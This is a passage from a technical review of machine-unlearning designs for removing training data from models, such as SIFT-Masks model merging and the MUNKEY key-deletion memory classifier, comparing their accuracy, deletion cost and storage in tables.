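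Deleting whole records reduces accuracy more. QSS-E was less accurate than QSS-L on all 15 datasets, by a median of 5.27 points. On ImageNet, QSS-E scored 46.2% and QSS-L scored 66.2%.

Ridge regression on the same frozen features is a strong competitor. It can delete a whole record with one rank-one update and has no schema to rebuild. Tavory and colleagues ran it on two text datasets and compared it with QSS-L, which was slightly ahead. Against QSS-E, which gives the same guarantee as ridge regression, the result is reversed:

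| Dataset | QSS-L (labels only) | QSS-E (whole records) | Ridge regression (whole records) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 89.9% | 84.6% | 89.5% |
| SST-2 | 85.4% | 79.8% | 83.7% |

Results on two datasets aren't conclusive, and ridge regression fits only a linear formula to the features. Still, an operator with a good encoder should probably try ridge regression first.

### Subtracting one user's fine-tuning

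Totals can also be made of weights. Kuo, Setlur and colleagues (2025), in *Exact Unlearning of Finetuning Data via Model Merging at Scale*, fine-tune a separate copy of a pretrained model for each user and record how far every weight moved. Adding up these changes gives one merged model:

$$\overline{M} = M_0 + \sum_{c} \tau_c,$$

where $M_0$ is the pretrained model and $\tau_c$ is user $c$'s change (in the experiments, Kuo and colleagues take the average). To delete a user, the operator subtracts $\tau_c$. Storing every $\tau_c$ would take as much space as storing every user's model, so the operator repeats that user's fine-tuning at the time of the request and subtracts the result.

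The deletion is exact, up to rounding, for everything a user contributed to fine-tuning. But it works only if the repeated run produces the same weights, which requires deterministic software, the same kind of hardware and the user's data. The operator therefore has to keep the data to be able to delete its influence.

Plain merging fails with many users because their changes interfere with one another. When models for 200 invented authors were merged, the average probability of a correct answer was only 0.09. Other researchers had reduced the interference with masks, which select the weights in the merged model that matter to one user. Those masks depend on the merged model, so removing one user of 500 would mean fine-tuning again for the other 499.

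Kuo and colleagues' method, SIFT-Masks, makes each user's mask independent of the other users. Before any training, the operator draws a random sign for every weight. Each user's fine-tuning can then only move a weight in the direction of its sign or leave it unchanged. The mask records which weights moved, using one bit per weight. Applying it to the merged model raised the probability of a correct answer to 0.94.

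In a test on 2,500 Reddit users, SIFT-Masks with LoRA adapters predicted a comment's forum with 82% accuracy. Separate adapters for each user scored 86%, a single model fine-tuned on everyone's comments scored 74%, and plain merging scored 59%. The masks and merged weights took up 3 gigabytes, compared with 95 gigabytes for the separate adapters. The 82% figure applies to users who have their own mask. New users, and users whose data the operator has deleted, get the plain merged model.

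Kuo and colleagues report that deletion takes up to 250 times less computation with merging. That figure is based on the number of user datasets the operator must retrain on if all 500 users leave one by one, which is about 125,000 for a single shared model and 499 for merging. The saving is smaller when measured in training steps. Training one user's model took 20 steps and training the shared model took at most 800, so merging reduced the steps for a single deletion by at most a factor of 40.

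### Deleting keys from a memory

*Models Designed to Forget* (Laguna, da Silva Gonçalves et al., 2026) describes MUNKEY, a system that resembles the others but is not exact. MUNKEY classifies images using an external memory, which holds a key and a learned token for each training image. A frozen encoder computes the key, and the token is meant to capture what is particular to that image. To classify a new image, MUNKEY finds the most similar keys, runs the classifier once with each of their tokens and averages the results.

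Deleting an image means removing its key and token, which takes almost no time, while the fastest of the heuristic methods that Laguna and colleagues tested took 106 seconds on CIFAR-10. But the classifier was trained on every image, including the deleted one, and deletion doesn't change its weights. The other tokens were trained with the classifier, so they may also carry some of the deleted image's influence. Only the list of remaining keys is certain to match what retraining would produce.

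Laguna and colleagues call the separation between memory and weights a tendency built into the design "rather than a strict formal guarantee". They encourage this separation by randomly hiding either the image or its token during training, so that the classifier can't rely on one alone. After they deleted a random 10% of CIFAR-10, the system's accuracy on new images was 92.6%, compared with 92.4% for the same system retrained without the deleted images. An attack that tries to tell deleted images from unseen ones did little better than guessing. These results are good for a heuristic, but they are only averages.

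A plain nearest-neighbour classifier, which can delete a record exactly, scored 91.1% on CIFAR-10. Giving up exactness raised that score by only 1.5 points, but on a set of skin-disease images it raised the score from 74.6% to 81.1%.

A separate problem is that the frozen encoder was pretrained on ImageNet, which includes one of the benchmarks, Tiny ImageNet. Deleting a Tiny ImageNet image from the memory therefore leaves it in the encoder's training data. Laguna and colleagues also trained an encoder on a fifth of the data, which they set aside and never deleted from, but this fixes the problem only for the keys and not for the classifier.

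### What each design costs

The accuracy figures below come from different tasks and baselines, so they can't rank the designs against one another.

| Design | What it can delete exactly | Work per deletion | Work per prediction | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S3T | Fine-tuning records, if $A$ drops incomplete slices | Switch off layers; retrain after many requests | One run per shard | 0.3 points on average for Llama 2 7B before any deletion; more as layers go |
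| Examples in the prompt | Records the operator may select as examples | Choose the examples again | About three times as much with two short examples | Little on some tasks, much on others |
| QSS-L | Labels | Subtract; rebuild for 1 request in 200 | Encoder, base model and a few look-ups | At most 2 points behind SISA on 11 of 15 datasets |
| QSS-E | Whole records | As for QSS-L | As for QSS-L | A median of 5.27 points more than QSS-L |
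| SIFT-Masks | All of one user's fine-tuning data | Repeat that user's fine-tuning and subtract | One run with the user's mask | 4 points behind separate adapters for 2,500 users |
| MUNKEY | The memory entry only | Remove the entry | One run per retrieved neighbour | None measurable against its own retrained version on CIFAR-10 |

Muresanu and colleagues observed that, among the methods they studied, those that needed less compute for deletion always needed more for prediction. QSS and SIFT-Masks largely avoid this trade-off, but QSS loses accuracy when it deletes whole records, and SIFT-Masks needs a stored mask for every user. With 500 users and full fine-tuning, the masks take up as much space as 16 copies of the model.

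All the designs work better with a stronger frozen network, because the deletable part then has less to learn. When Kuo and colleagues replaced a 70-million-parameter base model with a 700-million-parameter one, the accuracy of SIFT-Masks on Reddit comments rose from 29% to 78%. But stronger networks have usually been trained on more data, which makes it harder to be sure that a record someone wants deleted was not in that data.
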